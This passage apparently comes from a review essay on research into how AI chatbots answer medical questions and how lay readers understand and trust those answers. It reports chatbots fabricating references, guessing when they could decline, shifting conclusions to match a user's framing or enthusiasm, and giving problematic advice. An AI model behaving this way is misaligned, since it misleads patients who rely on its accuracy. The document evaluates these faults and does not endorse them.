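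Even when Liu and colleagues pooled all 36 answers to each question, about a quarter of the Cochrane studies never appeared. The missing studies tended to be small, with a median of 97 participants, against 195 for those cited at least once. After adjusting for a study's age, how often other papers cite it and whether it is free to read, each doubling of the sample size raised the odds of appearing by 50 per cent. If a trial of 100 people had an even chance of appearing in at least one of the 36 answers, a trial of 200 would have a 60 per cent chance and a trial of 400 a 69 per cent chance. The cause is unclear. Search engines may rank well-known trials higher, or the models may give large trials more weight as evidence.

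Older chatbots did worse. In one earlier audit reviewed by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT identified one of 24 relevant trials and Bing AI identified two. In another, Claude 3.7 did best of six systems, finding 5 of the 14 studies in an obstetric review. Different questions and prompts make these figures hard to compare with the 2026 ones, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress. The problem also extends beyond medicine. In PaperAsk, an audit that covered many sciences, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed between 48 and 98 per cent of the time when asked for several references at once.

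### What a missing study costs

Recall counts every study equally, which reviewers don't do when they pool results. Suppose a review covers ten trials, two with 1,000 participants each and eight with 50 each. A chatbot that finds only the two large trials has a recall of 20 per cent but covers 2,000 of the 2,400 participants, while one that finds only the eight small trials has a recall of 80 per cent but covers 400. Since the chatbots mostly missed small trials, their recall probably understates how much of the evidence they covered. Missing small trials would do more harm with a rare disease, where there may be no large ones.

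The ban on using reviews is a bigger reason for caution, because a patient would have no need to impose one. The ban was necessary because a chatbot could otherwise have found the Cochrane review online and copied its list of studies. But the most useful thing a chatbot can do for someone asking about weight-loss medicines may be to find that review and report it accurately, in which case it hardly matters how many of the trials it could have found by itself. Claude mentioned a Cochrane review in 66 of its 240 answers despite the ban, which might have helped a real patient.

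Liu and colleagues also did not check whether the chatbots' conclusions were right, so their study can't be used to estimate how many answers would have misled a patient. The recall of 39 per cent means only that a chatbot lists some of the relevant studies and leaves out others, and the selection partly changes each time.

### Sources with something to sell

A chatbot that chooses its own sources may not choose studies. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test with questions closer to those worried families ask, such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and "Are stem cells good for autism?" Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and colleagues ran 540 queries on six chatbots, from five cities in Europe and North America, and sorted the 5,025 links the chatbots returned.

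Of the links, 49.1 per cent led to research institutions, 23.4 per cent to businesses that sell treatments, and only 3.7 per cent to government and other public bodies. The share leading to businesses that sell treatments was 53 per cent for Meta's Llama, 28 per cent for Gemini, 24 per cent for ChatGPT, 8 per cent for DeepSeek, 4 per cent for Claude and 0.8 per cent for Grok. Many of the stem cell businesses use the language of research to make claims about treating these conditions that the evidence doesn't support, which makes the businesses hard for a lay reader to recognise.

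Marketing seems to have shaped what the chatbots found. About one in six of the commercial links went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells and that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells just to appear in more searches. The same tricks can affect a chatbot that relies on a search engine and a person using one, but the person sees the clinic's name and advertising before reading the claim.

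Snyder's team counted links, and a chatbot can link to a clinic while warning that its treatment is unproven, so 23.4 per cent is not the share of answers that recommended stem cells. The difference between chatbots is more informative. Llama and Claude received the same kinds of questions, but one linked to sellers about 13 times as often as the other, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over the problem.

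### How the wording of a question changes the conclusion

The wording of a question can affect a chatbot's answer even after the search for evidence is over. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which Liu and colleagues cite, isolated this effect by holding the evidence fixed. The experiment gave eight models the abstracts of the trials behind each of 368 Cochrane reviews, then asked about the treatment in both positive and negative forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?"

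The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Llama and two small models built for medicine. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by whether it meant the outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or uncertain. Two answers counted as agreeing if they were classified the same way.

Answers to the positive and negative versions of a question agreed 72.0 per cent of the time. Yun and colleagues also asked the positive version twice to see how much of the disagreement came from the wording, and those answers agreed 76.2 per cent of the time. The framing therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, a small effect that appeared in all eight models.

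The baseline is more worrying, because when a model got the same question and the same abstracts twice, its two answers pointed in different directions almost a quarter of the time. Not all of these pairs were flat contradictions. A pair would also count as disagreeing if one answer took a position and the other called the evidence uncertain, and the judging model must have made some mistakes. Still, a patient who asks once has no way of knowing that asking again might have produced a different answer.

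Framing had a larger effect in longer conversations, which are closer than single questions to how people use chatbots. In the positive version, the user first asked how effective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's good experience and enthusiastic online testimonials, then asked for reassurance that it was safe, and finally thanked the chatbot for recommending it. In the negative version, the friend and the testimonials were discouraging. The two versions agreed 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent when the researchers ran the positive conversation twice. This 7.7-point loss of agreement was almost twice the loss with single questions.

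Some of the paired questions aren't quite equivalent. In one pair, the user asked for studies showing either that a treatment is good for a condition or that it is harmful, so even careful answers might draw on different trials. But the effect was largest when the user asked how effective or how ineffective a treatment was, and those two questions should get the same answer.

When Yun and colleagues rewrote some of the medical terms in plain language, at roughly the reading level of a ten-year-old, the models' answers were about as consistent as before. This is encouraging for non-experts, but the models were given the right abstracts either way. The researchers acknowledge that in ordinary use the wording also affects which pages the search finds. Someone who asks whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's may well get pages that promise a cure.

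A question can also contain a false assumption, which the best answer starts by correcting. Yun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which leading models, when asked questions about cancer, corrected such assumptions less than half the time.

### Expert ratings of whole answers

Experts have to read chatbots' finished answers to learn how often those answers would mislead someone. For *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (*BMJ Open*, 2026), Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok 50 questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each field rated the answers.

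The experts rated 30 per cent of the answers as somewhat problematic and 19.6 per cent as highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The experts also looked for false balance, in which an answer presents scientific and unscientific claims as if they had similar support, so an answer could count as problematic without containing a false statement.

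The widely circulated finding that half the answers were problematic is easy to misread. The researchers chose fields full of misinformation and wrote questions meant to push the chatbots towards bad advice. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but they acknowledge that it may overstate how often ordinary users get such answers. The models they tested are also old now.

Chatbots did much worse on open questions, which usually called for a list, than on closed questions, which asked them to choose from set responses, often with only one right answer. According to ScienceAlert, 32 per cent of the answers to open questions were highly problematic, against 7 per cent for closed ones. A chatbot that has to name several treatments or diets has more chances to include a bad one. Anyone who judges a chatbot by its scores on multiple-choice medical exams will therefore expect too much of it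 when a patient asks an open question.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that performance also varied by subject, with the chatbots doing best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. This may be because health authorities publish a great deal of clear advice about vaccines and cancer, while much of the online material about diet and sport comes from people selling something.

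Most differences between the five chatbots were not statistically significant, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58 per cent) were highly problematic. That is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant difference in overall quality, since it would leave only 20 highly problematic answers among the other four chatbots. The figure probably covers all of Grok's problematic answers, including the milder ones. In Snyder's test, Grok linked to clinics least often. The two teams used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, but a chatbot that cites respectable sources does not necessarily give sound advice.

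Less hostile questions tend to produce better results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) tested four newer chatbots (ChatGPT 5.5, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash) on injuries to a band of cartilage and ligament in the wrist. Of 44 answers, 8 contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, all from Copilot and Gemini, and none gave potentially harmful advice. This is only weak evidence that newer systems do better, because each chatbot gave just 11 answers and few companies have an interest in spreading misinformation about wrist injuries.

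### Whether the sources exist and support the claims

The best-known fault in chatbot citations is fabrication. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) checked 115 references from ChatGPT-3.5. They found that 47 per cent were to papers that did not exist, 46 per cent were to real papers but contained errors, and 7 per cent were both real and accurate.

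Fabricated citations have become much rarer in at least some settings. In 720 chatbot answers, Liu and colleagues found only 23 citations that they could not trace to any real publication, all from Claude. Of the 7,676 citations they could match to a real study, 3.0 per cent had a wrong author, year, journal or similar detail. The rate was 5.9 per cent for Claude, 1.5 per cent for ChatGPT and 0.2 per cent for Gemini.

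*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) had less reassuring results. It tested the chatbots on questions about a common skin condition and found reference fabrication rates of 18.2 to 50.0 per cent for ChatGPT and 10.0 to 58.3 per cent for DeepSeek. Claude gave no specific references for 70 per cent of the questions. The models were slightly older than those in Liu's test, but web search more likely explains the gap, because a chatbot that copies a reference from a page it has retrieved has much less need to make one up than a chatbot working from memory.

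A real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. This is harder to audit, because someone has to split the answer into separate statements and compare each one with the page it cites. SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in 2025, automates the comparison for medical answers. Yun and colleagues report that, when SourceCheckup was applied to a version of GPT-4 that could retrieve documents, the sources fully supported the answers to only 30 per cent of the questions from the general public. The model did better on questions from medical experts.

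"Fully supported" is a strict standard. A long answer fails if one sentence lacks backing, and a sentence that its source doesn't support may still be true. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Liu and colleagues tested much newer models, but they checked only whether the studies existed and had the right details, not whether they supported what the chatbots wrote about them. The sharp fall in fabricated references therefore isn't evidence of a similar fall in unsupported claims.

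A link to a real paper may make an unsupported claim harder to catch than a fabricated citation would. A reader who searches for a fabricated paper and finds nothing has a reason to doubt the claim, but one who finds a real paper on the right subject may stop there. Checking further means reading the paper, which is what most non-experts wanted the chatbot to spare them. A claim can also match its source and still mislead. Yun and colleagues cite work by Wong and colleagues, who found that commercial chatbots with search sometimes presented facts out of context and reinforced patients' misconceptions.

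### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Sometimes a chatbot's search finds nothing useful, or it doesn't search, and the model has not learned the answer in training. The chatbot can then tell the user it can't answer, or guess. The chatbots in Tiller's test declined to answer only 2 of 250 questions, and their answers carried few caveats. Non-experts who are told that the chatbot can't answer know to look elsewhere, but a guess looks the same to them as a well-founded answer.

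The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. Its November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported a rate of 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's earlier *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's strong overall results partly to lower hallucination.

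The 59 per cent is not the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are wrong. It is a share of the questions that the model did not get right, and it shows how often the model gave a wrong answer to those questions when it could have declined. In simplified form:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The number of wrong answers a user sees also depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly. The table applies the two published rates to three imaginary chatbots, each answering 100 questions. The numbers of correct answers are invented.

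| Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 60 | 24 | 16 | 29% |
| 59% | 90 | 6 | 4 | 6% |
| 4% | 30 | 3 | 67 | 9% |

The chatbot that knows 90 of the answers guesses as readily as the one that knows 60, but its users will see far fewer errors. It also gives a slightly smaller share of wrong answers than the cautious chatbot, which declines two questions in three. A low guessing rate alone does not show that a model knows much. In an earlier ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. The highest accuracy in that ranking was 67 per cent, for Claude Fable 5.1, so even the most knowledgeable model had many chances to guess.

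AA-Omniscience tests the recall of facts, which is a different task from weighing a body of research. A chatbot that can search may find a fact that its model can't recall, and a question such as whether a diet prevents heart disease often has no single correct answer. The rates are most relevant when someone asks about an obscure study or a rare condition and the search finds little.

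## Experiments on whether plain-language summaries improve understanding

Readers can misunderstand an accurate summary, so researchers have to test what people learn from reading chatbot summaries. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group reads, which may be a technical text, a lay summary by an expert or a page of search results. Chatbot summaries show the clearest benefit when the comparison is a technical text.

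### GPT-4 against the scientists' own summaries

Markowitz ran one of the first such experiments, using the short "significance statements" that *PNAS* asks scientists to write for readers outside their field. Markowitz compared these statements with the abstracts of 34,584 papers, using a simplicity score that rewards common words, short words and sentences, and an informal style. The statements were simpler than the abstracts by only 0.31 standard deviations. GPT-4 wrote statements from 800 of the abstracts, following the journal's instructions, and these were simpler than the scientists' statements by 0.58 standard deviations. This was mainly because GPT-4 used more common words. Its style was just as formal as the scientists'.

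Markowitz had 250 people in the United States read a statement about each of five studies, written by either GPT-4 or the scientists. After each statement, they answered a multiple-choice question and then summarised the study in their own words on a separate page. They understood the studies better when GPT-4 had written the statement. The gain was clearest in their summaries, which were more accurate and more detailed.

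An ordinary reader would probably gain less than this. Markowitz tested only the 20 pairs of statements, out of 800, that differed most in how common their words were, so the result describes the most favourable 2.5 per cent of cases. GPT-4's statements may also have covered different points, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of simpler words from that of different content.

Language models also wrote and marked the tests. Google's Gemini wrote the multiple-choice questions, two other models checked the answers, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o graded what participants wrote. The grading models weren't told which version a participant had read. But GPT-4 had written half of the statements, and it might have given higher grades to answers that echoed its own phrasing. This possible bias matters most for the free summaries, where the gain was clearest. Having people grade even a sample of them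 would have helped to check for it.

The evidence that simple summaries raise trust in scientists is weaker than the evidence that they improve comprehension, which comes from a larger set of texts. In an earlier experiment with 274 people and five pairs of statements, participants rated the supposed author of GPT-4's versions as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent. With the larger set of 20 pairs, the differences in credibility and trustworthiness were no longer statistically significant, but the lower rating for intelligence remained. Markowitz suggests that the wording differed less in the larger set, or that the effect depends on the field of science.

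### Google's test in six subjects

A much larger experiment avoided most of these problems. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested a Google system with 4,563 people. The system used Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite difficult passages in simpler language while keeping all the information. The team refined the model's instructions automatically over 824 rounds, using other Gemini models to score each rewrite for readability and for lost, added or distorted claims. Ordinary users don't have instructions refined in this way, although newer models may need less refinement.

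The 31 passages came from biomedical papers, biology news, legal documents, finance, English literature, and news about aerospace and computing. People could not take the test on a subject they had a background in. The researchers wrote two five-option questions for each passage before seeing the simplified versions. They then randomly assigned participants to read the original, the simplified version or both. Only half of the participants could look back at the text while answering.

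Among people who could look back at the text, those who read the original answered 44.3 per cent of the questions correctly and those who read the simplified version answered 48.2 per cent, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was about as large among people who had to answer from memory, although they got fewer questions right with either version.

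The gain averaged 3.9 points but varied widely by subject. It was 14.6 points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for legal documents. Assuming the six subject groups were of similar size, the average implies that readers of the simplified texts in the other two subjects, biology news and literature, did about two points worse than readers of the originals, a difference small enough to be chance. The benefit therefore seems to be largest for biomedical papers, the kind of text chatbot users ask about when they want to know what the research says.

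The question with the largest gain, 38 points, asked what happens to the lungs of people who have both pulmonary fibrosis and emphysema. The original described "unexpectedly preserved lung volumes, while in contrast gas exchange is impaired". The simplified version said that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly. A reader who knew nothing about lung disease could find the answer there but might not recognise it in the original. Gains tended to be larger on questions that few readers of the original got right, as one would expect from the argument from access.

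Even so, people who read the simplified version answered fewer than half of the questions correctly with the text in front of them, and guessing would have got a fifth right. Guidroz and colleagues think scores were low in every group because the paid survey-takers hurried. A patient with emphysema would read the passage more carefully. That might increase the benefit of simpler wording, because the patient would take in more of the text, or reduce the benefit, because a determined reader can look up the hard words.

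The questions also covered only what was in the passage. One passage described experiments on whether semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, makes rats drink less alcohol and changes how male mice respond to alcohol. One question was how the researchers had measured the drug's effects on the mice. Someone could answer correctly and still conclude that the drug treats alcoholism in people. A test of whether non-experts understand research would also need questions about whom the finding applies to and how strong the evidence is, because chatbots tend to drop those details when they summarise a study.

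Scores on a few questions were lower after simplification. Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether this happened by chance or because the rewriting had distorted the text.

### How good the human summaries are

Scientists' own lay summaries are often easy to improve on. Rinderknecht (2025), in *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, had ChatGPT write new summaries from the abstracts of 204 papers in *Cancers*, a journal that requires a lay summary with every paper. One prompt followed the journal's guidelines, and a longer one also asked for an American sixth-grade reading level (about age 11 or 12). Two experts in the field rated each summary for accuracy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written it. Higher reading-ease scores mean easier text.

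| | Scientists | ChatGPT, simple prompt | ChatGPT, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reading ease | 20 | 36 | 47 |
| Summaries rated below 4 for accuracy by at least one expert | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Summaries of the wrong length | 140 | 40 | 39 |
| "High-quality" summaries | 11 | 112 | 161 |

The last row understates the quality of the scientists' summaries. To count as high-quality, a summary had to be reasonably readable, accurate, and between 120 and 150 words long. The scientists' median length was 117 words, so many of their summaries failed for being slightly short, which would matter little to patients. The accuracy ratings are better evidence in ChatGPT's favour. Twelve per cent of the scientists' summaries received a rating below 4 from at least one expert, compared with 1 or 2 per cent of ChatGPT's.

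The study did not test the summaries on lay readers, which Rinderknecht calls its most important limitation. The reading-ease formula counts the words in each sentence and the syllables in each word. A high score was to be expected because the longer prompt instructed ChatGPT to score as high as possible on this formula. ChatGPT still missed the requested level by a wide margin, and its summaries were at the level of the final year of American high school on a standard measure.

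Cochrane's plain language summaries are a harder test for chatbots, because Cochrane's writers have detailed guidance and more practice. According to *ReLay*, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025) found that people understood human-written summaries better than those by language models, although they rated the two about equally. This is a reason for caution about the trial by Ágústsdóttir and colleagues, in which assessors rated the quality of ChatGPT-4o's summaries higher than that of Cochrane's, because the trial did not test what the assessors had learned.

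*ReLay* reports a better result for chatbots. Fifty people in the United States with no medical training first read three of Cochrane's own summaries. For three other Cochrane reviews, they asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote each person a personal summary based on those questions. Their average score on comprehension tests was 9.83 with the personal summaries and 9.03 with Cochrane's. Of the 50 people, 27 scored higher with the personal summaries and 13 scored lower.

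Participants got a new summary and a chatbot's answers to their questions at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. They also always read Cochrane's summaries first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The researchers point out that scores jumped at the switch to the chatbot instead of climbing steadily, which suggests that practice doesn't explain the whole gain. Only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first stage finished the experiment, and those who stayed may have been more patient readers or more comfortable with chatbots.

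The two results may not conflict, because Guo and colleagues compared finished summaries, while *ReLay*'s participants could ask about whatever confused them. If most of the benefit comes from asking questions, a chatbot's advantage is that it can answer them, and its prose may be no better than a good human writer's. An experiment that let people question a chatbot after reading a Cochrane summary would help settle this.

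Personalised summaries may also be less accurate. In a separate test, *ReLay* had models adapt summaries to a reader's profile and checked the explanations the models added, such as definitions, against the medical literature. For GPT-5.2, the share that could be confirmed fell from 64 per cent without personalisation to 51 per cent with a structured profile. Some unconfirmed explanations may have been true, because the check used only five short extracts for each claim.

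### Felt and tested understanding

In many studies, researchers ask people whether they understood a text but never test whether they did. For example, in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026) report two randomised experiments in South Korea with 500 people who had at least mild insomnia and 500 who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Each person read about a digital therapy (software that delivers a treatment) for their problem. Half read the manufacturer's explanation, and half read a version that GPT-4o had simplified and three psychiatrists had checked. Before and after reading, participants rated how well they understood the therapy from 0 to 4.

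| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Insomnia**, simplified | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| **Insomnia**, original | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| **Smoking**, simplified | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| **Smoking**, original | 1.32 | 1.35 |

The manufacturers' texts barely changed how well people thought they understood. The simplified versions improved this more, but their readers still rated their understanding below the middle of the scale. GPT-4o had also made the paragraphs clearer and emphasized key points, while the originals appeared as plain text. Some of the gain may therefore be due to formatting, which can be done without a language model.

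Seo and colleagues asked no factual questions, and they acknowledge that only a test of knowledge could confirm the benefit. A smoker who has read the simplified text may feel better informed and still be unable to explain what the software does or whether it is meant to replace nicotine patches. That feeling influences whether they ask a pharmacist or look further, but using the treatment properly depends on what they actually understand. If a text makes the smoker feel better informed without improving their understanding, they are more likely to act on a mistake and less likely to discover it. The easiness effect gives some reason to expect this from simple text, although the largest experiment on jargon failed to reproduce the overconfidence.

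Studies that measured both perceived and tested understanding show that the two can differ widely. In *ReLay*, people's ratings of the summaries had almost no correlation with their test scores. The study had 50 participants, so it could have missed a modest correlation, but probably not a strong one. Guidroz and colleagues found that simplified texts raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The increase was significant even for biology and literature, where accuracy seems not to have improved. They concluded that confidence is "not a good proxy for comprehension".

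Greater confidence can be useful, because people who are too unsure of a correct answer may not use it. For biomedical papers, confidence and accuracy rose together. But a study that measures only how well readers feel they understand can't show whether their added confidence is justified. The Korean experiments therefore show that simplified explanations are more welcome, which may affect whether people try a treatment, but they provide little evidence that these explanations improve understanding.

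Two hospital trials may show how real patients respond, though they too depend on patients' own ratings. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes the plans for AI-INFOCARE and AI-MEDTALK at a neurosurgery department in Dresden. Each was to recruit 300 patients, either before a discussion of treatment or on their discharge after surgery. Half would receive a plain-language version of their referral letter or discharge summary before seeing the doctor. A system based on Claude would write it, and staff would check it against the original. The researchers expected to publish results in summer 2026.

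Unlike paid survey-takers, these patients have a strong reason to read carefully. However, the main outcome is how they rate the conversation with their doctor, and the only measure of understanding is one question asking them to rate their own. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that developed the system. The documents are about each patient's own case, so even a strong result would be limited evidence on whether chatbots help people understand research.

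### Learning from an answer or from a search

Someone without a chatbot would usually search the web and read a few websites, many of them written for the public, rather than a journal abstract. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared chatbots with web search and concluded that people who learn from a chatbot's synthesis risk developing shallower knowledge. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) gives the total as seven experiments with 10,462 participants.

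*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or a Google search to learn about planting a vegetable garden, then had to advise a friend on how to do it. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. People who used Google gave longer and more original advice.

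ChatGPT might have supplied worse information, so the second experiment, with 1,979 people, gave everyone the same facts. One group saw them as a set of linked websites and the other as a single summary in the style of ChatGPT. The difference remained, as it did in a third experiment, on healthy living, which compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI overview. Melumad and Yun think the difference arises because people who search put in more effort. They have to compare sources and put the pieces together themselves, while a summary does this for them.

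infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who didn't know where the advice came from, found the advice based on AI answers less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Their judgments are stronger evidence than the participants' own impressions, but they may partly reflect the advice's length, and they don't establish which advice was correct.

"Shallower knowledge" is therefore an inference from how people felt, how long they spent and what they wrote. If ratings of understanding are weak evidence in favour of chatbots, as in the Korean experiments, they are equally weak evidence against them. People who learn the same facts in less time may report learning less because it took less effort. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) acknowledges the appeal of a polished answer, which "feels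 like effortless learning".

Originality is also a doubtful goal for questions about evidence. There are many good ways to plan a garden, so an unusual idea may help a friend. But if a thousand people ask whether vitamin D prevents colds, they should all come away with much the same answer, and variety would suggest that some had misread the research. Depth, in Melumad and Yun's sense, matters more when people have to use what they learned, for instance to adapt general diet advice to their own illness.

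Melumad and Yun's results are compatible with Google's because the two studies tested different situations. Guidroz and colleagues showed that simpler wording helps people understand hard passages. Melumad and Yun examined what happens when a summary replaces reading that people could already manage. A chatbot could well help someone facing a biomedical paper but do nothing for someone who would have found a good page from a health charity. A fair test of the second case would have one group research a medical question with a chatbot and another by web search, then ask both groups the same questions about the facts and the limits of the evidence.

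A few education studies have tested knowledge directly, with mixed results. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, compared learning from a language model with learning from search and found that the language model led to richer interactions but not to broadly better learning. The study had only 20 participants, too few to detect a moderate difference in either direction. In an experiment reported in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than before but scored lower on tests than students who used traditional methods.

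Larger collections of studies are more favourable. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025, all of which found that using language models in education was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. But students often have a teacher who sets the task and an exam that reveals what they have misunderstood. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new diagnosis usually has neither, and may ask only once.

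## Experiments on whether readers can tell sound answers from unsound ones

The experiments on understanding mostly gave people accurate texts, so they can't show how readers judge a chatbot's mistakes. Other experiments mix sound and unsound answers and ask people to judge each one. If the argument from misplaced trust is right, readers should rate sound and unsound answers about the same.

These experiments measure ratings and confidence, not decisions, which limits them in two ways. Someone who rates an answer four out of five for trustworthiness may still phone a doctor before acting on it. A rating also has no correct value. If readers give good answers 4.2 and bad ones 4.0, they distinguish the two poorly, but only a measure of calibration can show whether they trust the chatbot too much overall.

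### Medical answers from doctors and a language model

For *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians graded 56 per cent of its answers as high in accuracy and 44 per cent as low.

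The study's preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), describes three online experiments with 100 people each. The researchers kept 294 of the 300 participants. Each participant read ten answers picked at random from 30 replies from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the main experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Scores in the table are on a scale from 1 to 5, except those in the first row.

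| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Found it trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would look for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' replies and said they would be about as likely to follow them. They trusted the high-accuracy AI answers only 0.2 points more than the low-accuracy ones, and felt slightly more need to look further after the low-accuracy ones. The only significant differences that Shekar and colleagues report in these rows are between the high-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' replies, in the first three rows. They also warn that people would seek unnecessary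 medical attention, but the last row gives little support for this, and seeing a doctor after reading a dubious answer may be the best thing a patient can do.

The "low accuracy" label did not always mean that an answer was false. Each of the four physicians gave an answer three points for "yes, accurate", two for "maybe" and one for "no", and a total of nine or less counted as low, so even an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" got the label. The physicians also knew that they were grading AI answers. When six other physicians graded AI answers and doctors' replies without knowing which was which, they found no significant difference in accuracy, while three of the original four, who did know, gave the AI answers lower marks. Some of the answers that lay readers were judged wrong to trust may therefore have been reasonable.

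The doctors' replies were also a low standard, and matching a quick forum reply is much less impressive than matching a doctor in a consultation. The replies averaged 47 words, and PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors tend to post on such forums voluntarily, probably meaning to be useful rather than thorough. Some doctors typed carelessly, and one reply about how a football player should tape his fingers has several misspellings. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand, even though the two sets were similar in length and scored similarly on a readability formula, which wouldn't detect a garbled sentence.

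In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". Someone who saw only GPT-3's answer would have no reason to doubt it, and might take its hedge as a sign of caution.

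Participants also only imagined being the patient. They had no symptoms to compare with the answer and risked nothing by saying they would follow it. Real patients might be more careful, or more eager to believe good news. GPT-3 is now very old, and newer models make fewer errors, but we can't tell from the study whether their remaining errors are easier or harder to spot.

### Recognising who wrote an answer

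In another of the three experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did no better than chance, guessing correctly about 50 per cent of the time for doctors' answers and low-accuracy AI answers, and 53 per cent for high-accuracy AI answers. They rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

This result matters more for forums and patient messages, where a reader may not know who is replying, than for chatbots, whose users know where the answer comes from. Recognising the author is also a different skill from recognising a good answer. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants correctly identified who wrote both a therapist's answer and a model's answer to the same question about 45 to 60 per cent of the time, well above chance, but whether they could do so made no significant difference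 to how they rated the answers.

In the last of their experiments, Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to be told that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label made high-accuracy AI answers seem more trustworthy than the other two labels did, but it had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. Shekar and colleagues suggest that a respected source and a good answer reinforce each other, which would mean that readers don't simply defer to the label. But the experiment compared three labels on many measures for three kinds of answer, so a few significant results could have appeared by chance.

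The closest test with research summaries is *LLM or Human?* by Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026). Its 69 readers were not lay people, since all had some training in computing or statistics and most had or were working towards a doctorate. They read abstracts of machine learning papers published before ChatGPT's release. Each abstract was either the scientists' original, a version that the small model Llama 3.1 8B had written from the full paper, or the same model's edit of the original. About half of the readers had to guess which kind they were reading, and the rest were told.

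The guessers were right 35 times out of 98, compared with about 33 expected by chance. They identified only 3 of the 33 abstracts that the model had written from scratch. One reader attributed such an abstract to "a well educated researcher", while another thought the complicated phrases in an abstract written by a human must have come from a language model.

Readers then rated their agreement with statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" from −2 to +2. The table gives their average trust, estimated from six of these statements.

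| Who wrote the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who were told |
|---|---|---|
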